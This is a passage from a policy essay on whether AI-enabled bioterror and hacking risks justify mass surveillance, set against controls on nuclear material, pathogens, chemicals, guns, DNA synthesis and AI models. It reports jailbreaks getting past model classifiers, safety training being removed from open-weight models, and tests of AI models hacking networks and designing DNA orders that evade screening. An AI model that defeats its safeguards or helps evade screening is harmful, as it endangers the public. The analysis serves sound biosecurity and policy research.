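That is encouraging, but it is not enough to determine P. If 10,000 people a year had qualified since 2001, they would have accumulated about three million person-years, and none of them is known to have started an epidemic on purpose. A common statistical rule is to divide three by the number of person-years to get the highest plausible rate, here about one in a million per year, or ten times the highest rate in the table. To rule out rates above one in ten million, Sotos's 180,000 scientists would have to go about 170 years without an attack.

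Individual cases show more clearly what kept attackers from doing more harm. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins sent the anthrax letters, though he killed himself in 2008, before any trial. If he did send them, he had the skill to do so, because he had studied anthrax for about two decades at an army laboratory. But he may not have wanted to kill as many people as he could. Some of the letters told the recipient to take penicillin, and he chose an agent that is not contagious.

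Aum Shinrikyo came closer to combining the will and the ability to cause mass-casualty harm. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) recount in *Existential Terrorism* that its leader, Asahara Shoko, came to believe that the cult must bring about the apocalypse, from which he would emerge as a new Christ. After failing to win election to the Japanese parliament, Aum turned to violence and sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, as well as a device for causing earthquakes. In 1993 it released anthrax from a building in Tokyo, but used a harmless vaccine strain, and nobody is known to have caught the disease.

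Aum's sarin attack on the subway killed people, but according to Transformer it could have killed hundreds, and perhaps thousands, if the cult had released the gas as it originally planned. Aum had money, trained scientists and years to prepare, and it still failed at the last stage, which shows how hard mass killing has been even for a determined group. Its failure is also a reason to worry about AI models that are good at planning, since Aum planned badly.

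Other attackers had more limited aims. In 1984, followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh gave 751 people in Oregon food poisoning, hoping to keep voters away from a local election, and nobody died. In 2013, James Dutschke, a martial arts instructor in Mississippi, harmed nobody when he posted letters containing the poison ricin to President Obama, a senator and a judge, apparently to frame a rival.

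Derrick Tin and colleagues counted 33 biological attacks in the Global Terrorism Database between 1970 and 2019, which killed nine people. Their count includes both groups and individuals, so it doesn't give a separate rate for people acting alone. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen bioattacks in history. Definitions differ, but both counts are too small to show whether ignorance is what keeps people from carrying out such attacks.

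### People who want to end the world

Kallenborn and Ackerman use the term "existential terrorism" for violence by people outside government that could cause human extinction or a global collapse of civilization. They think it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's eight billion people want this, whether from despair, delusion or private beliefs. They also find three kinds of ideology that could lead a group to want it. Some believers want to destroy a corrupt world so that a better one can replace it. Some radical environmentalists regard humanity as a disease of the planet. And a strict form of negative utilitarianism, the view that morality consists in reducing suffering, could imply that ending all life would be kind. Kallenborn and Ackerman know of no violent group that has openly adopted this last view.

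A group can do more than an individual, but it has to find members who share its goal and will keep it secret. In 1972, the American group RISE planned to kill off humanity with disease and repopulate the Earth with a few people it considered enlightened, but two of its recruits went to the police. Apocalyptic groups may also want less destruction than they seem to. The sociologist Mark Juergensmeyer interviewed members of Aum after the subway attack and concluded that they had expected to survive a nuclear war started by others and to hold power in Japan afterwards.

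Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that terrorists are extremely unlikely to cause existential harm in the near or medium term. They think engineered microorganisms are the only existing weapons that could plausibly let a small group attack humanity directly, and natural obstacles make it hard for any disease to kill everyone. However, they note that the level of skill required is falling. In 2017 a small company made horsepox, a relative of smallpox that is harmless to people, from DNA it had ordered. The DNA cost about $100,000, according to Transformer.

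They also describe two indirect routes that take less skill. Terrorists might sabotage a measure protecting humanity from another danger, such as a mission to deflect an asteroid, or an attack might distract governments so much that they neglect a greater threat. Both would require remarkably bad luck. Their conclusion is about extinction and collapse, so it gives little reassurance about an attack that kills a million people, which would need a much less perfect weapon.

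In 2020, Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson modelled a biological attack as a chain of steps and found that a few powerful actors currently pose more risk than many weak ones. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an attack takes ten steps and a million amateurs try it. If each amateur has a 10 per cent chance of getting through any one step, the expected number of completed attacks is 0.0001. Ten governments with a 90 per cent chance at each step would be expected to complete three or four. But if a new tool raised the amateurs' chance at each step to 50 per cent, they would be expected to complete nearly 1,000, making them the greater risk even though no one's intentions had changed.

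### A bet on a million casualties

In 2017 the astronomer Martin Rees bet the psychologist Steven Pinker $400 that bioterror or "bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event that unfolded within six months and started no later than the end of 2020. The bet was still unsettled when UnHerd described it in 2021. Covid-19 had caused enough casualties, which under the terms could include people who needed hospital treatment. But Rees would win only if the virus had escaped from a laboratory, and investigators had not established whether it had.

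If Rees had won on those grounds, the result would have been evidence about accidents, not about how many people want to commit murder. Sotos's P does include accidents, since it covers every reason somebody might set off a catastrophe. He mentions a pandemic in the late 1970s whose virus had apparently been preserved in a laboratory. A win for Pinker would not have proved much either, because even if the yearly chance of such an event were 5 per cent, Rees would lose a four-year bet about 81 per cent of the time.

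Rees (2021), in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, credits medical advances with vastly improving health and notes that average life expectancy had risen by seven years in 25 years. The research behind some of those gains also increases the number of people who could misuse it.

### Whether AI changes the numbers

Amodei fears that AI will raise both the number of people able to cause mass-casualty harm (Sotos's E) and the chance that each of them does so in a given year (P), since the newly able would lack scientists' restraint. Raising E alone could be disastrous. If 100 million people could end civilization, and each had a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so each year, the median survival time would be about seven years.

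Amodei considers the best objection to be that people may not use the ability, and the record of trained biologists supports it. But we can infer little from that record about violent people without training, because they have never had the choice. Transformer describes the average American mass shooter as a man in his mid-thirties, acting alone and without special expertise. He already has a gun, and he might still prefer it if an AI model made a plague attack difficult rather than impossible. Amodei thinks an attack is unlikely to happen as soon as it becomes widely possible, but he expects the risk to become serious when added up over millions of people and several years. He also fears that more selective weapons could attract those with a grudge against people of a particular ancestry.

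How much AI helps people is easier to test than how they would use that help. Amodei reports that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested AI was providing substantial help in several relevant areas, "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success". He thought models without safeguards were approaching the point where they could guide someone with a degree in a science other than biology through the whole process of making a biological weapon.

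*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the largest public laboratory trial, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they tried to teach themselves five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models of the time, without the usual filters. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

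The trial had only nine successes, so it could easily have missed a real effect. People with AI got further in 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and 69 per cent of them grew cells, compared with 55 per cent of the others. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes the doubling that Amodei mentions but not the tripling.

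*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that many of those who failed to assemble DNA had used the wrong materials or method, often because the models had given them bad advice. The original analysis counted 56 people with AI as choosing the right materials, of whom 12 succeeded. Only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method, so the success rate at the manual work could be as high as 41 per cent, rather than 21 per cent. The result is therefore weaker evidence than many people thought that we are protected by the need for practical skill, which nobody learns by reading.

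Those 29 may have been the more capable participants, so 41 per cent is probably too high for novices in general. Still, bad advice from AI models is a much weaker protection than novices' lack of manual skill, because developers can fix the advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. The trial tested AI models that are now more than a year old, and a repeat with current ones might well find more uplift.

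AI helps far more when the work is done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four sets that allowed a comparison, though the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help, which suggests the novices used them badly.

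The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) draws the same distinction between digital analysis and laboratory work. It says that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. It also reports that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. Accurate guidance removes one of the obstacles that stopped participants in 2025, though users may still be unable to follow it.

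*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested a kind of judgement that laboratory work requires. AI systems were given the records behind 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked what experiment to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met just over 40 per cent of the criteria. The systems interpreted earlier results well but rarely chose the right next step, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. Supplying such a hint usually takes an expert. This fits what most biosecurity specialists told Transformer, that they worried more about skilled attackers with AI than about beginners. If they are right, AI may for now make a few dangerous scientists more capable without greatly increasing the number of attackers.

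Developers have to judge the risk of each new model before such questions are settled. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which the company Reflection tested whether its Beam model helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than an existing model, Kimi K3, did. The comparison is sensible because an attacker could use the existing model anyway. But nobody tested the novices' plans in a laboratory, and the trial was too small to give a statistically significant result. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

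Companies' official risk ratings have nevertheless become more worrying. Transformer reported in February 2026 that OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 under its AI Safety Level 3 protections, but admitted it was unsure how uplift in a test translates into uplift in the world. Companies use these ratings to decide how cautious to be, and the ratings should not be read as estimates of E.

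### Breaking into computer networks

The most dramatic recent evidence concerns hacking. GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" rating for cybersecurity, as Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. A model gets this rating if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when told only the goal. Irregular's outside assessment, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

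On 1 December 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Both models broke into it without human help in every run they completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The institute had reported the first success by any model against its simulation of a small, weakly defended network only in April. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

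The test made the attack easier in some ways, because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still responded to the result by saying that organisations must reassess their resilience, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

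In 2024, criminals hacked a company that analyses blood tests for London hospitals, and one hospital trust later found that the resulting delays had contributed to a patient's death. But to kill thousands, an intruder would have to use control of computers to cause physical harm in many places at once, before staff could disconnect the machines or work by hand. Amodei considers cyberattacks much less likely to kill people than biological attacks, and he is more hopeful that defenders can keep up with them.

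AI's rapid progress in hacking shows how quickly a skill barrier can fall, but it doesn't mean progress will be as fast in biology. A hacking attack can take place entirely on a computer, where an AI model can try something, see the result and try again within seconds. Someone making a pathogen has to wait for cells to grow, and an AI model cannot yet do all the manual work for them.

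## Whether controls on access work without watching everyone

Anyone trying to make a pathogen still needs physical supplies, and sellers can refuse to provide them. Controlling access can replace general surveillance only if dangerous projects depend on a few such purchases. These purchases are easiest to control when the item is scarce, few suppliers sell it, few people have a lawful use for it, and an order from the wrong person looks odd.

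The number of lawful users matters most for liberty. A check that wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of people would produce 300,000 false alarms in a country of 300 million, but only 100 among the 100,000 customers of a specialist industry. Police can investigate 100 people individually, with a judge's permission where they need it.

### Nuclear material

Controls on nuclear material come closest to working without watching everyone. Nobody can mine highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes an industrial plant. The number of countries holding at least a kilogram of weapons-usable material has fallen from more than 50 in the early 1990s to 22. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors check the nuclear material records of states that have promised not to build bombs, and the rules barely affect anyone outside the industry.

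Lack of material is a far greater barrier to building a nuclear bomb than lack of knowledge. Between 1964 and 1967, the Livermore weapons laboratory asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb from public sources, and they produced a design that the laboratory considered workable. No terrorist group is known to have obtained enough material for a bomb, although Aum Shinrikyo and al Qaeda both tried. The International Atomic Energy Agency has recorded more than 4,000 incidents of lost, stolen or smuggled radioactive material since 1993, but few involved highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and most of those involved only grams.

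These records cannot include thefts that nobody noticed, and guards sometimes fail. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters cut through the fences at a plant in Tennessee where the United States stores enriched uranium, and painted slogans on the building. Even so, this control has lasted 80 years against determined groups, which is strong evidence that guarding an input can work.

### Dangerous pathogens

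Pathogens are harder to guard because they multiply and many live in the wild. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a laboratory technician in Ohio with links to white supremacists, ordered plague bacteria by post from a commercial collection. The company sent him three vials and became suspicious when he called to complain about the delay. Prosecutors had to charge him with fraud because owning the bacteria was legal.

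Congress regulated transfers of such organisms the following year, and after the anthrax letters of 2001 it required anyone holding them to register and undergo background checks. The Federal Select Agent Program now covers about 230 laboratories and other organisations. Scientists notice the rules far more than the public, which hardly notices them at all. In 2010 Beatrice Dias and colleagues compared the number of research papers published with the funding awarded, and estimated that the rules had made work on these organisms two to five times as expensive.

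The programme closed the route Harris used. Showing that it prevented an attack is harder, because attacks with these organisms were very rare before it began. The programme also does little about people with lawful access. A panel of psychiatrists concluded in 2011 that Bruce Ivins's medical history should have kept him away from anthrax, and that the information had been available to anyone who looked. Registration does not prevent carelessness either. In 2015 the American army discovered that one of its laboratories had spent about a decade sending nearly 200 other laboratories live anthrax that it believed was dead.

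### Chemicals for explosives

Some ingredients of homemade bombs are also used for cleaning, farming or maintaining swimming pools. A 2019 European Union regulation, which replaced a weaker one from 2013, bars members of the public from buying certain chemicals above set concentrations, though countries may license exceptions for some of them. Businesses can still buy them for their work. Sellers, including online marketplaces, must report suspicious transactions within 24 hours.

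Reports from shops can help. In April 2015, staff at a shop near Frankfurt told the police about a couple who had bought an unusual quantity of one such chemical under a false name. Police found a pipe bomb in the couple's home. A court later convicted the husband of weapons offences but could not establish that he had planned an attack. Other attackers still got their materials. The earlier regulation was in force when bombers used homemade explosives to kill 32 people in Brussels in 2016 and 22 in Manchester in 2017.

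The exception for businesses is a weakness that no such rule can entirely avoid. Before Anders Breivik killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, eight of them with a bomb, he registered a farm so he could buy fertiliser without attracting attention. Norway's security service had also received his name on a customs list of people buying chemicals from abroad, but did not follow it up in time.

The United States concentrated on large sites. The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, which began in 2007, covered about 3,200 plants and warehouses holding dangerous chemicals. Their owners had to secure the chemicals and submit staff names, which officials checked against a list of suspected terrorists. Officials received about 9,000 new names a month and found more than ten people on the list over the years. Inspectors found at least one security gap in more than a third of inspections.

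The programme ended in July 2023 because its legal authority expired. The House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to renew it, but one senator, Rand Paul, blocked a quick vote in the Senate. This is the danger of automatic expiry mentioned earlier, since the programme lapsed even though hardly anybody in Congress opposed it. We can learn little from the lapse about whether the programme prevented attacks, because attacks on American chemical plants were already so rare that several years without one would prove nothing.

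### Firearms

Guns are the hardest case because they have few of the features that keep controls unintrusive. Private owners in the United States have roughly 400 million of them. Guns last for decades, millions of people use them lawfully, and buying one attracts no suspicion. Federal law requires background checks by licensed dealers but not by most private sellers.

Controls can still reduce killing. In 2020 Alexander McCourt and colleagues estimated that a Connecticut law requiring a licence to buy a handgun cut gun homicides by 28 per cent, and that repealing a similar law in Missouri raised them by 47 per cent. They found no clear benefit from background checks without licences. Each estimate depends on predicting how many gun homicides one state would have had under different laws, so the direction is more believable than the exact figure.

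Australia had 13 shootings that killed at least five victims in the 18 years up to 1996, when a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur. The government then banned most rapid-fire long guns, tightened licensing and bought back about 650,000 weapons. No shooting killed five or more victims again until 2018. But in December 2025 a father and son killed 15 people at a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney, and the father held a licence for his guns.

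This is a good result for a control on weapons that kill dozens, but it would be a failure for a weapon that kills a million, because one licensed murderer in 30 years would be too many. Homemade substitutes also tend to be worse weapons. Japan allows very few guns, and the man who assassinated former prime minister Shinzo Abe there in 2022 used one he had built himself and killed no one else.

### A secret that got out

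In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), the case about the magazine article on hydrogen bombs, the government tried to control knowledge rather than objects. It relied on the Atomic Energy Act, under which information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out from public sources. Judge Robert Warren accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but he stopped its publication because it might help a country build a hydrogen bomb sooner, and he thought that wrongly allowing publication could lead to everyone's death.

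During the case, a researcher found government reports containing similar secrets on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, then explained the ideas in a letter that a Wisconsin newspaper printed. Although the government could watch one magazine, it had no way to watch everyone capable of reaching the same conclusions.

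Nobody outside a government has built a hydrogen bomb in the decades since the article was published, because a reader would still need the guarded material. A free country that controls the materials can tolerate failing to keep such information secret. The same failure could be disastrous if the materials were easy to get.

### Ordering DNA

Biology is moving in that direction because the genetic sequences of many viruses are public and companies make DNA from sequences for a fee. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* recounts how a journalist from *The Guardian* had a fragment of smallpox DNA delivered to a private address in 2006. Screening software compares an ordered sequence with those of dangerous organisms, and if it finds a match, staff check whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group,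 have screened orders voluntarily for nearly two decades.

Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2026), in *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening*, tested the voluntary screening system. With the knowledge of law enforcement, they ordered fragments of DNA from the 1918 influenza virus, which killed about 50 million people, from 38 companies. They used a false name and the address of an office with no laboratory. Thirty-six companies sent the fragments. Only one of the 36 asked for evidence of authorisation, because it had noticed DNA for the toxin ricin, and it sent the influenza fragments without comment. The results reflect screening in October 2023, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center.

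Amodei's description of the 36 companies as fulfilling an order containing the virus's sequence is true but easy to misunderstand. The companies sent DNA fragments, not a virus. Each fragment was legal to sell and harmless by itself, though together they covered everything needed. Someone would still have had to join the fragments and then turn the DNA into an infectious virus, which is the harder step. Many people also have some immunity to the 1918 strain from its modern relatives. Edison and colleagues point out that if a release had even a 10 per cent chance of causing a new pandemic, the expected death toll would still be several million.

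The test could not show how many companies had missed the danger and how many had recognised it and shipped anyway. Several consortium members told the researchers that they had recognised the sequences. They had no legal reason to refuse the orders, and delaying them would have sent customers to less careful competitors. No company could see what the customer was buying elsewhere. Several weeks later, by which time the police were supposed to have spoken to the companies, the researchers sent undisguised orders to eight American firms outside the consortium, and all eight filled them.

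Law may change this quickly. After France publicised in 2024 that its rules, which carry criminal penalties, covered some DNA fragments, companies serving French researchers began to adopt screening tools. Edison and colleagues report that these companies had earlier turned down even free ones. Esvelt helped found SecureDNA, which offers a free screening tool, so he has a stake in the argument, though not an obvious financial one.

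### Screening laws

NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a screening policy that the United States issued on 5 November 2026. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen every order above a short minimum length, verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, will test the screening software and send suppliers trial orders. The software will report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI.

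The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, which print DNA in the laboratory. These machines must block any job that approved screening software has not authorised, except for limited offline use under set conditions. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

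The policy does not bind private laboratories, companies or individuals who take no federal money, and an attacker would presumably take none. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about 25 per cent of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. A supplier that serves only customers without federal funding can ignore the policy. A future president can also change it, and NIST's work depends on funding from Congress.

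Two bills would make screening of DNA orders mandatory across the whole market. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741 in January 2026, and H.R. 10197 reached the House on 31 August and went to committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI have called for such a law, as have leaders of American companies that make DNA. Ossoff (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the White House about their letter, which warned that the need for knowledge may stop being a barrier to biological weapons. AI companies have an interest in asking another industry to provide the protection, but the DNA companies would also benefit, because a law would bind the competitors who undercut them.

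The European Union does not yet have a binding EU-wide rule on screening. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025, partly because national screening rules differ or do not exist. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, report that the Act would require every company selling or making synthetic DNA in the Union to screen, with fines of up to 5 per cent of worldwide annual revenue. They expect it to be adopted in 2027. According to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*, it would also cover benchtop machines. The agreement reported in Euronews' *EU ministers reach consensus on Biotech Act directive* (2026) concerned a companion law and left these screening rules unsettled. EMJ's *Council Advances European Biotech Act Reforms* describes that law as covering modified microorganisms and organ processing.

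Britain published voluntary guidance for DNA companies and their customers in October 2024. No binding global standard exists, so the scrutiny an order receives can depend more on where the customer places it than on how dangerous it is, according to *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*.

A strict American law would also bind foreign companies that sell in the United States. Mehta and Hopkins think such a law could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of the world's orders. Edison and colleagues did not test Chinese companies, but they cite an estimate that these companies supply 40 per cent of the market. Some of the largest Chinese companies belong to the consortium and say they screen, but China has no national screening policy.

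### How much screening could stop

In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set 2030 targets for more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and for 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want DNA to stay cheap and easy to get for legitimate customers.

Suppose 80 per cent of suppliers screen orders, and 90 per cent of those catch a dangerous one. A buyer who chooses a supplier at random is caught 72 per cent of the time. If being caught only leads to a refusal, he can try again, and after three suppliers he has about a 63 per cent chance of finding one that will sell to him. If every refusal leads to a report and the police stop him, his chance stays at 28 per cent however many suppliers he planned to try. Reporting therefore lowers his chance of success more than a modest improvement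 in the screening software would, which makes direct reports to the FBI one of the most valuable parts of the American policy.

An attacker who knows which companies are careless will buy from one of them. Monrad and colleagues want policies and disclosures to make this hard to find out. That makes sense against attackers, but it also prevents voters from learning which companies comply. A regulator could publish overall results and keep the names of failing companies private while they fix the problem.

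Screening DNA orders burdens few innocent people, because most of the public never orders DNA, and it does not require a government to read every scientist's orders. Edison and colleagues describe free software that detects dangerous sequences with few false alarms while keeping customers' designs private. They want researchers to register online before buying regulated DNA fragments, and suppliers to check the registration automatically. The EESC (2026), a committee that advises European Union institutions, prefers to license the people who may receive dangerous products, as governments do for chemicals used to make illegal drugs.

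### Filters on AI models

AI companies can guard their models in a similar way as long as people use them through the companies' own computers. A classifier, a separate AI system, reads requests and answers and blocks those that would help with a biological weapon. The main model is also trained to refuse such requests, and the classifier is a backup for when users defeat that training with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to make a model ignore its rules. Amodei reports that classifiers account for close to 5 per cent of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models.

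An earlier version had greater drawbacks. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic reported that their filters cut the success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent. The filters increased the computing required by about 24 per cent and made the model refuse an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary requests. Refusing to answer a student's harmless question is a small injustice compared with arresting them.

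These filters slow attackers down but don't keep all of them out. In December 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested. But the time its experts needed to get past the safeguards against biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. A filter that takes an expert a day to defeat may still stop the impulsive, unskilled person Amodei fears most. It offers less protection against trained scientists, whom most biosecurity specialists consider the greater worry.

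Amodei also warns that a company could save money by removing its classifiers, and nothing requires companies to keep them. DNA suppliers have the same incentive to cut safeguards, and the test of 38 companies shows what can happen as a result. Five per cent of running costs is a reasonable amount to spend on classifiers that protect the public, but a company competing on price would notice the expense.

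### What AI laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to follow what they publish. They must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who raise concerns and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

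Neither law makes a company use a classifier. A company that has promised one in its published plan can change the plan, but California then requires it to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the public would at least learn that the protection had gone. The FRONTIER Act would add independent audits. An auditor can reveal a weak classifier, but someone still needs the power to require a better one, which Amodei's proposed regulator would have.

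### Who gets the unguarded model

Filters also hinder legitimate work, because a vaccine researcher and an attacker may ask the same question. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic dealt with this by releasing one model in two forms. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.2 is available only to cybersecurity and biomedical research organisations that apply for access. Transformer reports that the Nuclear Threat Initiative has recommended tiered access for specialised biological design tools too.

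Vetted access has most of the features of a mild control, since one supplier can check a limited number of customers while everyone else keeps the ordinary uses. But Anthropic decides who qualifies, and a small laboratory it rejects may fall behind approved competitors. No American law entitles the laboratory to a reason or an appeal. By Pettit's test, a company with this much discretion could dominate its applicants even if it treated them all fairly.

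Anthropic knows its own models better than a ministry would, and a government that chose who could use the best AI might favour its friends. It would be sensible for legislators to set public criteria, companies to check applicants against them, and an independent body to hear appeals. Europe's rules on explosives already let a public authority license buyers while shops check the licence. A similar licence for AI would let a researcher prove her credentials once instead of to every company, but an authority that wrongly refused her would shut her out of all of them, which makes the appeal more important.

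### Models that anyone can download

None of this works on an open-weight model once people have copied it. The classifier runs on the developer's computers, not in the downloaded copy. The developer cannot see what the user asks or close the account of someone who asks for help with a weapon. Users can also retrain the model to stop refusing. In an interview with Sina (2025), *Michael Nielsen on being a wise optimist about science and technology*, the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen recalled that Esvelt and his colleagues did this with an open model and got substantially more help towards making a pandemic agent, though still far from enough to cause a pandemic.

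In October 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the leading models by about three months on average. The gap is still a matter of months. The best open-weight models now come from Chinese companies, which American laws on AI developers may not reach. Restricting Mythos 5.2 could therefore keep its abilities from the public for less time than most laws take to pass.

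Most specialised biological design tools are already open and have no guardrails, according to Transformer. The research organisations RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and whether it was freely available, which suggests that developers had not been withholding the dangerous ones.

Developers could leave dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. David Manheim, founder of a non-profit concerned with long-term risks, suggested to the publication Transformer that they exclude the microbiology of infectious diseases from training data, though he accepts that this would make models less useful for some research. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested a similar approach by removing texts related to biological threats. The resulting models resisted extensive attempts to teach them the missing material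 and performed about as well on other subjects as models trained on unfiltered data. But they could still use dangerous information that someone supplied with a question, and they were far smaller than today's leading models. The method also depends on every developer choosing to use it.

Open-weight models make physical controls such as DNA screening more important. Suppose a company's safeguards stop 80 per cent of would-be attackers and DNA screening independently stops 72 per cent. Then 5.6 per cent get past both. If an open-weight model lets everyone avoid the company's safeguards, 28 per cent get through, five times as many. Jasper Götting of the biosecurity organisation SecureBio told Transformer that there should be several imperfect layers of this kind, most of which need not involve AI.

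The layers may not fail independently, because a capable model could also help its user deceive a DNA supplier. When Anthropic tested this before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, no model could reliably design orders that both escaped screening and worked. Models have improved a lot since then, so that result is only limited evidence that current ones can't.

### Surveillance with provable limits

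If the layers were no longer enough and individuals could easily cause millions of deaths, Nielsen told Sina, surveillance would be a very natural response. He dislikes the idea and cites the East German secret police and the Soviet purges as part of its terrible history. He suggests looking for "provably beneficial surveillance", which would protect people and give them better assurance against misuse than a government's promise.

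He is puzzled that Google, Apple and Facebook know so much about people and have abused it less than he would have expected. He does not think competition explains this, because giving up their services makes a person less effective at work and in life. He speculates that employees would refuse to build something horrible, and that selling advertisements is a fairly benign use of the information. Neither explanation would reassure people whose government chose its staff for obedience and wanted the information to find opponents.

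DNA screening suggests one possible design, though Nielsen does not offer one in the interview. Software can check an encrypted order against an encrypted list of dangerous sequences and reveal only whether there is a match. Customers keep their trade secrets, and the supplier does not learn the list. Outsiders can inspect the program to confirm that it does nothing else.

This works because a dangerous DNA sequence has a fairly clear definition. A system that searched everyone's conversations for plans of a massacre would have no such definition to rely on, and would have to tell real plans from jokes, novels and political anger. A mathematical proof can show that a program reports only what matches its list, but not that the list contains only what it should. If a government added the names of opposition leaders, the program would find them just as privately and accurately. Nielsen's idea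 is therefore most promising for narrow checks on purchases, where society has the least need for general surveillance, and least promising for a system like Bostrom's Panopticon.

### When guarding inputs is enough

For nuclear weapons, guarding the material has been enough so far, and better AI advice would not give an attacker uranium. Some attackers get past the controls on inputs for bombs and guns, but they usually kill dozens at most. Watching everyone to stop those remaining attackers would restrict freedom far more than the danger justifies.

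It is less clear that access controls can stop engineered pathogens without mass surveillance. Someone making one today probably needs synthetic DNA or an existing sample, as well as equipment and months of work, so governments have several chances to stop them. Most of these steps are poorly guarded, and governments could guard them better without monitoring the public. A country that does not yet require every DNA supplier to screen its orders has no good reason to claim that only mass surveillance can protect it.

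That could change if people could make DNA at home on unrestricted machines, with instructions for every step from an open model. Police would then have no supplier to question and no unusual purchase to investigate. But legislators could restrict the machines before they became common, as the new American policy begins to do. Once a million households owned one, taking them back would be like taking back guns, except that missing a few would be much more dangerous.

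Hacking may reach this stage sooner, because an attacker needs only a computer, an internet connection and a capable model. But governments can protect people without watching the attacker, by requiring hospitals and power companies to secure their networks. Bostrom's Panopticon therefore suits only attacks that use common materials, require slow and recognisable preparation, and leave too little time to prepare a defence. No known weapon that could kill millions meets all three conditions.

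## What attacks and security measures have done to democracies

Fifty years ago, critics of nuclear power predicted that free countries would have to give up much of their freedom to guard plutonium. Several countries have since handled large amounts of it, so the prediction can be checked.

### The plutonium economy

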